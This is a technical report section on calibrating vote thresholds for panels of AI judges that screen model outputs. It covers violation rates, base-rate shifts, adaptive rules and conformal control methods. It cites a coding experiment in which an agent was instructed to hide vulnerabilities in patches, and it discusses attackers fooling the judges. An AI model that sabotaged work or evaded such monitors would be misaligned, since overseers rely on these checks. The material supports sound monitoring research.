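The guarantee holds for any judges, so even a very poor panel can meet its target. El Halabi and Brandt make the equivalent point about prediction intervals, which can reach any coverage target by being uselessly wide. The table compares four panels, each with a violation rate of exactly 5%, for 1,000 outputs of which 200 are bad. The weak judges flag 60% of bad outputs and 50% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

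| Panel | Bad released | Good released | Good rejected | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent judges | 50 | 799 | 1 | 5.9% |
| Five judges with latent correlation 0.6 | 50 | 772 | 28 | 6.1% |
| Five weak judges | 50 | 327 | 473 | 13.3% |
| Random rejection of three outputs in four | 50 | 200 | 600 | 20% |

A low share of released outputs suggests that the panel is poor, and measuring it requires no labels. The share is 85% for the independent judges and 38% for the weak ones.

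The coding experiment in *Calibrating Conservatism* shows a similar tradeoff. An agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues, and half the time it was told to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. A step rule set how much weight the judges' concerns had in the choice of patch. With a 5% target, the system chose a sabotaged patch in 5.0% of cases, but it resolved only 14.3% of the issues. Always choosing the least thorough patch, which was never sabotaged, resolved 12.0%. Always choosing the most thorough one resolved 29.0%, with sabotage in 55.0% of cases.

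The number of judges made little difference to the sabotage rate. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and a 5% target, the rate was 7.1% with one judge and 4.7% with ten.

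## Moving the threshold without checked outcomes

The refit and step rules both require someone to find out which released outputs were bad. Votes are available immediately and cost nothing beyond the judge calls, so an operator may want to set the threshold from the votes alone. The simplest way is to keep the share of rejected outputs constant, but it is better to estimate the base rate of bad outputs from the share rejected.

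### Holding the rejection share constant

Suppose the panel rejects about 20% of outputs while 20% are bad, and the operator decides to keep the rejection rate there. The rule makes the panel stricter whenever it rejects less than 20% of recent outputs and more lenient whenever it rejects more.

When the base rate rises to 80%, this rule moves the threshold the wrong way. Even perfect judges could remove only 200 of the 800 bad outputs in every 1,000. The panel would release the other 600 along with 200 good outputs, for a violation rate of 60% and a contamination of 75%. The five independent judges would do no better. The rule would reject only outputs with all five flags, and would still have to release about a quarter of those. With the threshold left at three flags, the panel would have released 46 bad outputs.

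If the panel rejects a constant share q of outputs and the base rate of bad outputs is π, the violation rate is at least π − q, however good the judges are. When π is below q, at least q − π of all outputs examined are good ones that the panel rejects. For example, a majority vote rejects 75.5% of outputs when 80% are bad. If an operator fixed the share at 75.5% and the base rate then fell back to 20%, the panel would reject at least 555 of the 800 good outputs in every 1,000.

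Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, hold a share constant for a different purpose. They train a language model by having it write eight responses to each prompt, which a single frozen judge scores against a list of criteria. The model learns from differences between the scores, so eight nearly identical scores teach it almost nothing. The system quarantines such a group, meaning that it leaves the group out of the update. It does so if the standard deviation of the scores is at or below a cut-off, or if too many pairs of scores tie. A controller moves both cut-offs to keep the quarantined share at 20%. After each training step, it computes

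smoothed share = 0.9 × previous smoothed share + 0.1 × share in this step

new cut-off = old cut-off − 0.003 × (smoothed share − 0.20) / 0.20

The second line applies to the standard deviation cut-off, which starts at 0.03. A smoothed share of 30% would lower this cut-off by 0.0015. The smoothing limits the effect of one unusual batch but delays the response to a lasting change. Ten steps after a sudden jump, the smoothed share has moved 65% of the way to the new level.

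Adaptive thresholds raised the trained model's average score on eight benchmarks from 72.1 to 73.0, although the fixed version also froze the thresholds for switching between training phases. The choice of target quarantine rate mattered more, as a 10% target gave an average of 71.4, lower than with fixed thresholds. Even the 20% target may have been unreachable, because 24.5% of the groups examined during training had eight identical scores, and the system quarantines such groups regardless of the thresholds.

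A constant share is reasonable here because a quarantined group is uninformative rather than harmful, and a mistake wastes some computation. It also suits an operator whose human reviewers can handle 200 of every 1,000 outputs. The panel can send them the 200 most suspicious, as long as nobody assumes the other 800 are safe.

Rejecting a constant share of outputs is the right rule if the judges change but the outputs don't. If a provider updates a judge and all its scores rise by 0.1, a fixed cut-off will reject more good outputs, while a constant share will keep rejecting the same outputs. But a rise in scores may also mean that more outputs are bad, in which case a constant share is the worst response, so the operator has to know which of the two happened.

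### Estimating the base rate from the rejection share

The panel's rejection share, r, is a mixture of bad outputs caught and good outputs wrongly rejected:

r = πC + (1 − π)F

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (r − F) / (C − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. With the new base rate, the operator can use the rejection formula given earlier to find the best vote threshold.

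For the five independent judges under majority voting, C is 94.2% and F is 0.86%. When the base rate goes from 20% to 80%, the rejection share goes from 19.5% to 75.5%. If the panel rejects 38 of the first 50 outputs after the shift, the estimate is (0.76 − 0.0086) / (0.942 − 0.0086), or 80.5%. Its standard error is

√[r(1 − r)/n] / (C − F)

which is 6.5 percentage points for 50 outputs.

The estimate is precise enough to choose a whole number of flags. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold drops from three flags to two at a base rate of about 59%, which is more than three standard errors below 80%. An operator who only wants to stay under the 5% target can keep the majority rule up to a base rate of 86%. The estimate would exceed 86% in a little under a fifth of 50-output samples, and the panel would then switch to two flags unnecessarily. This would do little harm,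 because the two-flag rule makes fewer total errors at that base rate.

The estimate is much less precise for a lenient panel. Suppose the panel catches 25% of bad outputs and rejects 4% of good ones. The shift then raises the rejection share only from 8.2% to 20.8%, or from about four rejections in 50 outputs to about ten. Dividing by C − F, now 0.21, makes any error in the rejection share almost five times as large. With 50 outputs, the standard error after the shift is 27 points, and reducing it to 6.5 points would take about 880 outputs. A small sample can even give an impossible estimate, such as a base rate of −10% from a single rejection in 50 outputs.

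The operator can reduce this problem by using one vote threshold to estimate the share of bad outputs and another to decide which outputs to release. Suppose five independent judges each catch 25% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 4% of good ones. If 80% of outputs are bad, an estimate based on the number of majority rejections among 50 outputs has a standard error of 38 percentage points. Using the number of outputs with at least one flag instead reduces the standard error to 12 points.

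C and F should come from the panel's own decisions on labelled outputs, because calculating them from the individual judges' rates assumes the judges are independent. If the judges in the running example had a latent correlation of 0.6, an operator who assumed independence would estimate a base rate of 72% when the true rate was 80%.

A drop in the judges' accuracy does more damage. Suppose 80% of outputs are bad and the majority's catch rate falls from 94% to 70%, perhaps because an attacker found wording that fools the judges. The rejection share falls to 56%, and the formula then gives an estimated base rate of 59%. The operator would calculate a violation rate of 3.4% when the true rate was 24%, and the rule would relax even though the judges were missing more bad outputs.

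The number of flags each output gets can reveal some changes in the judges' catch rates. With the five independent judges, 5.1% of bad outputs and 7.3% of good ones get exactly two flags, so the share of all outputs with two flags can't exceed 7.3%, whatever the base rate. If each judge's catch rate fell to 61%, which gives the majority a catch rate of 70%, about 19% of outputs would get two flags and the change would be obvious. But if a quarter of the bad outputs came to look harmless to all five judges, they would get the same votes as good outputs, and counting flags could not reveal them.

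### What the labels contribute to the error

The standard errors above treat C and F as known. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty from measuring them on labelled outputs. In this text's notation, the variance of the estimated base rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + π²C(1 − C)/m₁ + (1 − π)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / (C − F)²

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled bad and good outputs. More votes shrink only the first term. With labels for 60 bad outputs and 740 good ones, the lenient panel's standard error after a shift to 80% is still 21 points, however many outputs the panel goes on to examine. With the same labels, the error for the accurate majority panel would be 2.6 points.

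It may therefore be better to use the labels on the current outputs and count the bad ones. A judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of output can meet the condition that Lee and colleagues derive only if its accuracy is above about 85%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and direct human labelling was more precise than the corrected estimate for all seven. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals for a model's win rate were 18 to 27 points wide, though they contained the true rate at least 95% of the time.

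By their formula, at a base rate of 80%, one label used to measure the accurate majority panel is as useful as about three used to count bad outputs directly. For the lenient panel, direct counting is about 22 times as efficient as measuring the panel. However, the operator can reuse the labels that measure a panel after the next shift, while a direct count is out of date as soon as the base rate changes.

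The two types of correction reuse the old labels differently. The difference correction, which prediction-powered inference uses, takes the average gap between verdicts and true labels in the labelled data and adds it to the new rejection share. Conditional calibration applies the old probabilities that a rejected or a released output is bad. The methods assume that this gap and these probabilities stay fixed, but a base-rate shift changes them. The table shows the average estimate each method would give if the operator labelled outputs at a base rate of 20% and the true rate then rose to 80%.

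| Method | Majority of five independent judges | Lenient panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection share, uncorrected | 75.5% | 20.8% |
| Difference correction | 76.0% | 32.6% |
| Conditional calibration | 73.2% | 25.6% |
| Correction with C and F | 80% | 80% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They held the true accuracy of the test data at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Only the correction based on the judge's two error rates stayed unbiased. It assumes only that those error rates are the same in both sets of data, which no longer holds if an attacker fools the judges.

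### Online label-shift methods

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem in classifiers and call it online label shift. The classifier receives a stream of cases whose class shares keep changing, and nobody reveals the right answers. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single prediction is enough for an unbiased estimate of the current shares. For the majority panel, one rejected output gives an estimated base rate of bad outputs of 106%, and one released output gives −0.9%. For the lenient panel, the two values are 457% and −19%. Over many outputs, these estimates average out to the true rate, but a single estimate is too far off to be useful.

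The estimates therefore need averaging, which requires choosing how far back to go. A long average is precise but slow to reflect changes. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, derive a similar trade-off for their online estimator, between how quickly it converges and how accurate it becomes. Most methods then use the estimate to *reweight* the classifier, which means applying the earlier correction to the odds, extended to any number of classes.

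The guarantees concern *regret*, the adaptive method's loss minus that of an ideal comparator. Static regret compares the method with the best single rule in hindsight, and dynamic regret compares it with the best rule at every moment. On the example stream that spends half its time at each base rate, an adaptive rule with no static regret might still make 33 errors per 1,000 outputs, the same as the fixed majority, while perfect switching would make 20.

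Wu and colleagues prove that static regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T outputs. Their proof for their main method, which adjusts the weights slightly after each case, assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights. They support this assumption with experiments, but Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, argue that it can hardly hold for a method that picks the most probable class. Bai and colleagues avoid the assumption by updating the classifier's parameters, and they bound dynamic regret instead of static regret. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, return to reweighting but treat the changing class shares as a curve to track through noisy measurements, which removes the need for any convexity assumption.

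In both later papers, average dynamic regret grows in proportion to (V/T)^(1/3), where V is the sum of all changes in every class share and T is the number of outputs. A shift from 20% to 80% bad outputs changes the shares of good and bad outputs by 0.6 each, so going there and back makes V equal to 2.4. Over 3,000 outputs, this gives 0.09 errors per output, before constants that the theory leaves open. Perfect switching between thresholds could prevent only 0.009 errors per output compared with the fixed majority. The guarantee is therefore useful over very long streams, but it doesn't ensure a benefit for a single shift of this length.

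The guarantees also need conditions that a panel may not meet:

- The judges must treat good and bad outputs as before. Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, describe a looser version in which the cases themselves may change, provided that some summary of them keeps the same distribution within each class. For a panel, the votes could be that summary.
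- C must differ from F. In the bound that Baby and colleagues prove, the main term is about three times as large for the lenient panel as for the accurate one.
- The operator must know C and F almost exactly. To simplify the analysis, Baby and colleagues limit the stream to a length on the order of the square root of the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 3,000 outputs would call for nine million labels.

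The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds, but the results depend on the kind of shift. Wu and colleagues sorted images from a stream that alternated between mostly dogs and mostly cats. When the mix switched every 1,000 images, averaging over the last 100 images gave an error of 8.85%, compared with 11.62% without adaptation and 10.24% for the best fixed weights. Averaging over the last 1,000 images gave 11.16%. A window of that length contains only images from the old mix when the new one begins. When the mix switched every 100 images, a 100-image window gave 12.15%, worse than no adaptation.

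Bai and colleagues propose a method that runs several step sizes in parallel, like the later method of Gibbs and Candès. On synthetic data that alternated between two mixes, it cut the error from 7.87% to 4.27% when 100 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. With one case per step, which is closer to how a panel works, the error was 6.03%.

On a natural stream, adaptation had no real advantage over a good fixed rule. Wu and colleagues classified 58,437 computer-science papers into 23 subjects, in order of submission. The unadjusted classifier got 27.21% wrong, the best fixed weights 25.56% and the best adaptive method 25.52%. Adaptation was still useful because an operator couldn't have known those fixed weights in advance, but averaging over the last 100 papers raised the error to 30.14%.

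### How many labels a threshold needs

An operator who resets the threshold from votes still needs labels to choose the initial threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labels a related decision needs. Its system accepts the verdict of JEV, the inexpensive judge that Iqbal and colleagues also tested, if JEV's confidence reaches a cut-off, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge, the fallback. The cut-off applies to one judge's confidence rather than to votes, but choosing it from a small labelled sample raises the same statistical problem.

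On 96 labelled pairs of answers, the lowest cut-off that kept the combined system within two points of the fallback's accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, depending only on which model was the fallback. A cut-off therefore can't be carried over from one system to another, even when the judge and the data are the same.

Li and colleagues tested how reliable the choice of cut-off was by repeating it 2,000 times with different samples from 1,850 pairs and GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. When they relied on the measured loss, the chosen cut-off lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 40% to 50% of the draws. More labels didn't help, because this method picks the most permissive cut-off that seems to pass, which leaves no margin within the tolerance.

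They then required the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to stay within two points. This reduced the failure rate to about 5% with either 96 or 192 labels. Choosing a separate cut-off for each of the two benchmarks reduced it further, to 0.6% with 96 labels and 0.1% with 192. These rates are somewhat optimistic because every sample came from the same pool.

Separate cut-offs helped because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, a single cut-off of 0.7 gained 0.8 points on the easier benchmark and lost 4.8 on the harder one. Easy pairs made up 83% of the test, so the overall loss was small. If hard pairs made up just over half of the stream, the same cut-off would lose more than two points, even with both judges unchanged.

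Li and colleagues also tried the cautious method on two new sets of difficult questions, with 100 labels for each. It set cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.99, sent 74% of the cases to the fallback and matched the fallback's accuracy exactly. JEV was weak on these questions, so the method's caution raised the cost but did not reduce accuracy.

An operator who estimates the base rate from votes can also be cautious by setting the threshold for the upper end of the estimate, 1.645 standard errors above the middle. With the accurate panel and 50 outputs, the operator would plan for a base rate of 30% when the estimate is 20%, and for 91% when it is 80%. To stay under the 5% target, the operator would keep the majority rule at the 20% estimate and move to two flags at the 80% estimate. For the lenient panel, an estimate of 80% has an upper end above 100%, so the operator would have to plan as if every output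 were bad.

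## Why an adaptive rule exceeds its target after a shift

An adaptive rule sets its strictness from past results. When the share of bad outputs rises, those results reflect the earlier, lower share, so the rule is too lenient at first and the panel releases more bad outputs than the target allows. Here, *overshoot* means this period above the target, which lasts until the rule catches up. In control engineering, the word means that a system reaches its target and then swings past it, usually because results arrive late or corrections build up. An adaptive rule needs time to catch up even if every result arrives immediately.

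### How long the refit rule takes to catch up

Suppose a panel examines 100 outputs at a base rate of 20%, then 100 at 80% and another 100 at 20%, with a target violation rate of 5%. For simplicity, suppose the operator can set the miss rate to any value, each result is known before the next output arrives, and the panel's results always match their expected values. A fixed rule that meets the target for the first 100 outputs has a miss rate of 25%, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. At a base rate of 80%, the same miss rate gives a violation rate of 20%.

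The refit rule chooses the miss rate that would have produced 5% over its whole record. If the base rate has averaged π̄ in that record, the rule sets the miss rate to α/π̄. At a current base rate of π, the panel therefore has

violation rate = α × (π / π̄)

When the base rate jumps to 80%, the record still averages 20% bad, so the violation rate is 4α, or 20%, the same as the fixed rule's. After 100 outputs at the new rate, the record averages 50% and the violation rate is still 1.6α, or 8%. Averaged over the whole period, it is

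α × (1 + 0.75 ln 5) ≈ 2.2α = 11.0%

When the base rate falls back to 20%, the record makes the rule too strict. The violation rate starts at 0.4α and rises to only 0.5α over the next 100 outputs, averaging about 0.45α, or 2.3%.

A longer record raises the violation rate further. If the panel had judged 1,000 outputs at a 20% base rate before the rise, its violation rate over the next 100 would average 17.6%. Even with the shorter record, the refit rule needs about 725 outputs at the new base rate to get within a tenth of its target.

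Just after the base rate falls back, the refit rule is too strict and rejects more good outputs than it needs to, which the violation rate doesn't measure. For five judges with a latent correlation of 0.6, it would reject about 11.5% of good outputs, while holding the target at a base rate of 20% requires rejecting about 3.5%.

### How long the step rule takes to catch up

For the step rule, suppose the miss rate is 1 − λ, where λ is the strictness. The right strictness is then λ* = 1 − α/π, which is 0.75 at a base rate of 20% and 0.9375 at 80%. On average, one update changes the gap between the current and the right strictness as follows:

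λₜ₊₁ − λ* = (1 − ηπ)(λₜ − λ*)

Gibbs and Candès derive the same geometric decline for their rule's average behaviour. With step size η = 0.05, the gap shrinks by 4% per output when 80% of outputs are bad, so it halves in 17 outputs. When 20% are bad, it shrinks by 1% per output and takes 69 outputs to halve.

The total overshoot is easier to find. The strictness has to rise by 0.1875, and it can do so only if the panel releases more bad outputs than the target allows. The number of extra bad releases is

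required change in strictness / η = 0.1875 / 0.05 = 3.75

This total doesn't depend on how the miss rate varies with strictness, as long as the rule reaches the new setting. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, discussed below, uses the same scaling, in which the excess is proportional to the distance from the new setting divided by the step size.

Over the 100 outputs at 80%, the step rule nearly completes the adjustment, and its violation rate averages 8.7%. Over the last 100 outputs, the rate averages 2.7%. The table compares these results with those of the other two rules. The figures were calculated for this report and are not experimental results.

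| Rule | 100 outputs at 80% bad | Final 100 outputs at 20% bad | All 300 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Refit | 11.0% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Step, η = 0.05 | 8.7% | 2.7% | 5.4% |

The step rule's advantage depends on its step size. With η = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a full adjustment would take 37.5 extra bad releases. The violation rate would average 17.4% during the 100 outputs at 80%, not much better than leaving the threshold alone.

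The overshoot also depends on how far the violation rate was below the target before the shift. With five independent judges under a fixed majority vote, the violation rate rises from 1.2% to 4.6%, which is still below the 5% target. An adaptive rule that relaxes until the rate is exactly 5% removes that margin, so the next rise in the share of bad outputs pushes the rate over the target.

### Why relaxing takes longer than tightening

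The step rule learns only from whether bad outputs are released. When bad outputs are rare, being too strict lowers the violation rate only slightly, so the rule gets only a weak signal to relax. In the example, a miss rate that is 5 points too low reduces the violation rate by 4 points at a base rate of 80%, but by only 1 point at 20%.

The rule can also adjust its strictness, λ, only gradually. A bad release raises λ by 0.0475, and any other result lowers it by 0.0025. Even if the panel released no bad outputs, lowering λ from 0.9375 to 0.75 would take 75 outputs.

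Experiments with prediction intervals show a similar asymmetry. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated a series whose average moved further from zero and later moved back. After the first change, the intervals from all six methods they tested missed the true value too often. After the second, the two methods based on the step rule were overcautious by a wider margin, and for longer, than the other four.

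Published recovery times depend on how recovery is defined. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) tracked prediction intervals through 640 observations after a sudden increase in noise. It reports an average delay of 546.6 steps for an adaptive method and 610.3 for one that used all past data. These figures probably overstate the time needed to adapt, because the criterion required coverage to stay within a band, which even a well-calibrated method can leave by chance. The averages include only runs that eventually met the criterion.

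### Late results make the rule swing past its target

In the simple model, the strictness approaches its new value smoothly and never passes it, but it overshoots when results arrive late. After a rise in the base rate, the rule keeps tightening in response to bad outputs released before its last corrections, so it becomes too strict before the results show it. After a fall, the same delay can make the panel too lenient and push the violation rate above the target.

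*The strong unstable manifold and periodic solutions in differential delay equations* (2024) shows that a continuous system with delayed feedback begins to oscillate when the strength of the correction multiplied by the delay exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. For the step rule, the strength is the share of the gap that it closes per output, ηπ. At a base rate of 80%, the rule closes 4% of the gap per output and begins to oscillate when results are more than about nine outputs late. At 20%, it begins to oscillate when the delay exceeds about 37 outputs. The swings die out as long as the product stays below π/2 (here the number pi, so about 1.57), which corresponds to a delay of about 39 outputs at the 80% base rate.

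With a delay of 20 outputs, for example, the violation rate stays at 20% for the first 20 outputs after the rise. It falls to the 5% target after about 45 outputs and below 1% by about the 60th, when the panel is rejecting nearly every bad output and many good ones. The panel releases about five more bad outputs than the target allows before the rate reaches 5%, and fewer than it allows afterward. The net excess is still 3.75, because the delay changes only the timing of the extra releases.

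Results that arrive in batches can cause larger swings. Wang and Simeone, whose examples include slow human annotation of answers, sum the delayed updates from all results that arrive in the same round. Suppose reviewers return results in batches of 50 and the base rate has just risen to 80%. The first batch contains about 10 bad releases, 7.5 more than the target allows, and raises the strictness λ from 0.75 to 1.125. The panel then rejects the next 100 outputs, because λ falls back below 1 only after two batches without a bad release.

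The rotating design that El Halabi and Brandt analyse uses a separate step rule for each position in the delay. This avoids reacting several times to the same old setting, but each rule has to make the whole adjustment separately. With ten rules and the example's step size, the violation rate would average 17.6% during the 100 outputs at 80%, compared with a little under 9% for a single strictness with a delay of ten. El Halabi and Brandt also propose judging a delay by its ratio to the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well for one kind of time series and less well for two others, and they note that an abrupt shift has no such natural time scale. For a panel, it is still useful to compare the delay with the length of the shift, since a delay of 20 outputs matters much more in a shift of 100 outputs than in one of 10,000.

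Smoothing the results before using them also acts as a delay. Gibbs and Candès replaced the latest error with a weighted average in which each error counted 5% less than the one after it. The settings moved more smoothly but followed almost the same path. The weighted average age of the errors is about 19 steps, so with a step size of 0.005 the product is only about 0.1. With the example's step size and a base rate of 80%, it would be about 0.76, which is enough to cause swings.

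### Integral terms and stored-up error

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) points out that the step rule is already an integral term, the engineering name for a correction based on the total error so far. Apart from its starting value, the rule's setting equals the step size times the sum of all past errors. An operator who sees the rule lag may want to add an integral term, which would be a second one.

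If the operator adds that sum to each update, the strictness can settle only when the sum returns to zero. The panel must therefore offset every extra bad release by staying below the target later. Its rate of bad releases can be at most 5 points below a 5% target, so offsetting one extra bad release takes at least 20 outputs. Even a small integral term therefore makes the rate fall below the target after a period above it, though an operator with a strict limit on total bad releases may want this.

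A related problem arises when the rule reaches a limit. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes integrator windup, in which a controller that has reached its maximum or minimum output keeps accumulating error. *SPPID* (2026) describes the same problem in optimisation, where a running total keeps falling without bound if a constraint is satisfied with room to spare.

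A step rule can exceed its target after a shift if bad outputs were previously so rare that releasing everything kept the panel below the target. If 3% of outputs are bad, a step size of 0.05 lowers λ by 0.001 per output on average. After 1,000 outputs, λ has fallen from 0 to −1, although the panel was already releasing everything at 0. If 80% of outputs then become bad, the panel releases about 27 outputs, 21 of them bad, before λ climbs back to 0 and the panel rejects anything. The rule allows these bad releases because the panel released 20 fewer bad outputs than the target permitted before the shift.

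Stopping λ at zero removes this problem and preserves the upper bound on the violation rate. Back-calculation is a gentler method that pulls the stored value towards the limit at a rate the engineer chooses. In the batch example, capping λ at 1 would halve the run of rejections, but a cap can break the long-run guarantee.

### Larger steps and shorter records

The simplest way to speed up adaptation is to react more strongly to recent results. The refit rule can use only the last 50 outputs, and the step rule can take larger steps. Either change makes the panel noisier when the share of bad outputs is stable. The table gives calculated violation rates for the same 300 outputs and the standard deviation of the violation probability while 20% of outputs are bad.

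| Rule | 100 outputs at 80% bad | Final 100 outputs at 20% bad | Noise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, η = 0.005 | 17.4% | 3.8% | 0.5 |
| Step, η = 0.05 | 8.7% | 2.7% | 1.5 |
| Step, η = 0.128 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.5 |
| Refit on the last 50 outputs | 7.1% | 3.7% | 3.1 |

The 50-output window is noisy because the target allows only 2.5 bad releases in it, so one more or fewer changes the measured rate by two percentage points. The window also discards most of the human labels. Larger steps are even noisier when bad outputs are common. With η = 0.128 and a base rate of 80%, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points, almost as large as the target. Larger steps also reduce the delay that the rule can tolerate.

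Pradheep, Reddy and colleagues (2026) met this trade-off in *FrugalSOT*, which runs small language models on a Raspberry Pi and passes a request to a larger model when the answer's relevance score is below a threshold. After each answer, the threshold moves part of the way towards the latest score. They report that the threshold oscillated when it moved more than 50% of the way and adapted too slowly when it moved less than 10%, so they chose 20%. They give no measurements for the other settings.

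Another option is to prevent the panel from becoming too lenient. If the operator in the example never lets the strictness fall below 0.85, the violation rate is 3% while 20% of outputs are bad. After the share of bad outputs rises, the violation rate starts at 12% instead of 20%, and the extra bad releases fall from 3.75 to 1.75. However, the panel rejects more good outputs whenever bad ones are rare. This may be acceptable if the judges are accurate enough that the increase is small.

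### Several step sizes at once

The best step size is large just after a shift and small the rest of the time. Gibbs and Candès approximate this in their later method by running eight copies of the step rule, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. The method averages the copies' settings, giving more weight to copies that have performed well, especially recently. After every result, it also redistributes a small share of the weight equally among the copies, so a copy that did badly between shifts can regain weight quickly.

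An earlier method also combined step sizes but gave old and recent results similar weight. In a simulation comparing it with the newer method, shifts went from small to large and back to small. The earlier method was slow to increase its average step size and never reduced it to match the smaller shifts. The newer method followed both changes and was only slightly worse when nothing shifted.

This method would require more labels. As with the refit rule, someone would have to check at least a random sample of the rejected outputs, because a more lenient copy might have released them.

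### Controllers with more terms

Angelopoulos and colleagues call their method conformal PID control, after the proportional-integral-derivative controllers common in industry. It sets a threshold on a forecast's error score by adding three parts:

- The first part is the step rule applied directly to the threshold.
- The second is a function of the summed errors that grows steeply once the sum becomes too large. It corrects the threshold itself instead of adding the sum to every update, so it doesn't have the repayment problem described above. It does make the overall correction stronger, which can cause swings if results are late.
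- The third is a forecast of the next score, from a separate model that looks for trends and seasonal patterns.

One test of conformal PID was to predict weekly COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with intervals meant to contain the true number 80% of the time. That target corresponds to two misses in ten weeks. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the official ensemble's intervals missed eight times and conformal PID's missed three times. The improvement came mainly from conformal PID's forecasting part, which learned from errors in other states. For a judge panel, this suggests looking for advance signs of a shift, such as a planned change of generator, as well as reacting to bad releases.

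Without advance signs, conformal PID still exceeds its target after a shift. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) measured the gap between its actual and target coverage in 1,000 simulated runs per condition:

| Change | Gap at the 10th forecast | Gap at the 50th forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Mean | 15.6 points | 5.0 points |
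| Variance | 13.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Mean and variance | 21.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Large change in mean | 24.2 points | 6.3 points |

By the 50th forecast, the gap had nearly returned to its normal 4.5 points, but a gap of that size would be a serious problem for a panel with a 5% target.

Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, extended the method to forecasts whose results arrive late. In electricity demand data from Victoria, Australia, an ordinary step rule missed too often in many 100-day windows after September 2014. The PID methods mostly avoided this but gave wider intervals. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the extra terms, because the step rule used a fixed step size of 0.005 while the PID methods scaled their steps to the largest recent error. Wang and Hyndman prove that the long-run guarantee still holds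 with delays, but they warn that it may be uninformative about short windows, which is where overshoot happens.

Liu and colleagues combined 343 PID controllers with different settings and gave more weight to those that had recently produced narrow intervals with few misses. The table shows their results for the simulation with abrupt shifts, averaged over 100 runs. The target coverage was 90%, and the last column gives the lowest coverage in any window of 500 observations.

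| Method | Overall coverage | Average width | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several step sizes (Gibbs and Candès) | 90.3% | 4.53 | 86.1% |
| Several step sizes (earlier method) | 90.1% | 4.44 | 84.8% |
| One PID controller | 90.0% | 4.26 | 88.8% |
| Best-weighted PID controller at each step | 89.7% | 4.15 | 86.7% |
| Equal average of 343 controllers | 90.3% | 4.27 | 88.8% |
| Weighted average of 343 controllers | 89.9% | 4.17 | 87.3% |

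All six methods had overall coverage within half a point of the target, but coverage in their worst windows was 1 to 5 points below it. The weighted mixture's intervals were 2% narrower than a single controller's, and its coverage fell further after the shift. It therefore makes the intervals more useful, but these results give no reason to expect it to reduce overshoot. For a panel, narrower intervals would correspond to rejecting fewer good outputs.

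### Revising old results

The refit rule adapts slowly because its record describes the old conditions. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, address this by updating the record. Ordinary methods keep the original error of each past prediction. Jun and Ohn's method refits the model after every new observation and recalculates all the errors in a window of recent data, predicting each observation from a fit that excludes it.

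The tests of the method used 1,000 simulated observations, with an abrupt change after the first 250 and a target coverage of 90%. Combined with the step rule, the method had 90.5% coverage in a linear setting, compared with 95.5% for the same model without the adjustment, and its intervals were 30% narrower. In a nonlinear setting, coverage was 90.3% instead of 93.7%, and the intervals were 19% narrower. Much of the benefit thus came from keeping intervals from staying too wide after the shift. The method works only for certain regression models that allow a shortcut in the recalculation. Even then, the computation per step grows with the square of the window size.

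Like most of the remedies described here, this one has been tried on forecasting rather than on judge panels, so the results may carry over only in part. A forecaster eventually sees every outcome, but a panel's operator may never learn whether a rejected output was good. The size of a forecast error also shows how far off a threshold was, while a bad release is a yes-or-no event.

For a pure base-rate shift, however, a panel can revise its record more easily than a forecaster can. Old outputs still show how often the panel misses a bad output at each threshold, and only the proportions of good and bad outputs are out of date. The operator can keep the miss rates from the whole record, estimate the current base rate from the judges' recent votes, and choose the threshold at which the miss rate times the base rate equals the target. Late labels don't delay the response, because the base rate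 is estimated from votes. In the example, estimating the base rate from the last 50 outputs gives the same 7.1% average during the high period as refitting on 50 outputs, but for a majority of five independent judges, the noise falls from about 3 points to 1.5 at a base rate of 20% and to 0.4 at 80%. Using the last 20 outputs reduces the average to 5.8%, with noise of about 2.4 points at the lower base rate.

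This rule, like any that relies only on votes, becomes too lenient if the judges start to miss more bad outputs. A step rule based on checked results would eventually correct this, so it may make sense to use the votes for a fast first adjustment and the step rule to correct the remaining error.

### Detecting or remembering a shift

Another approach leaves the threshold alone until there is good evidence of a shift. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds up the differences between actual and expected coverage at a fixed threshold. The sum stays near zero in stable conditions and grows steadily after a shift, so the method declares a change when it passes a limit. The method checks the largest deviation over many starting points, because positive and negative differences can cancel in a single running total.

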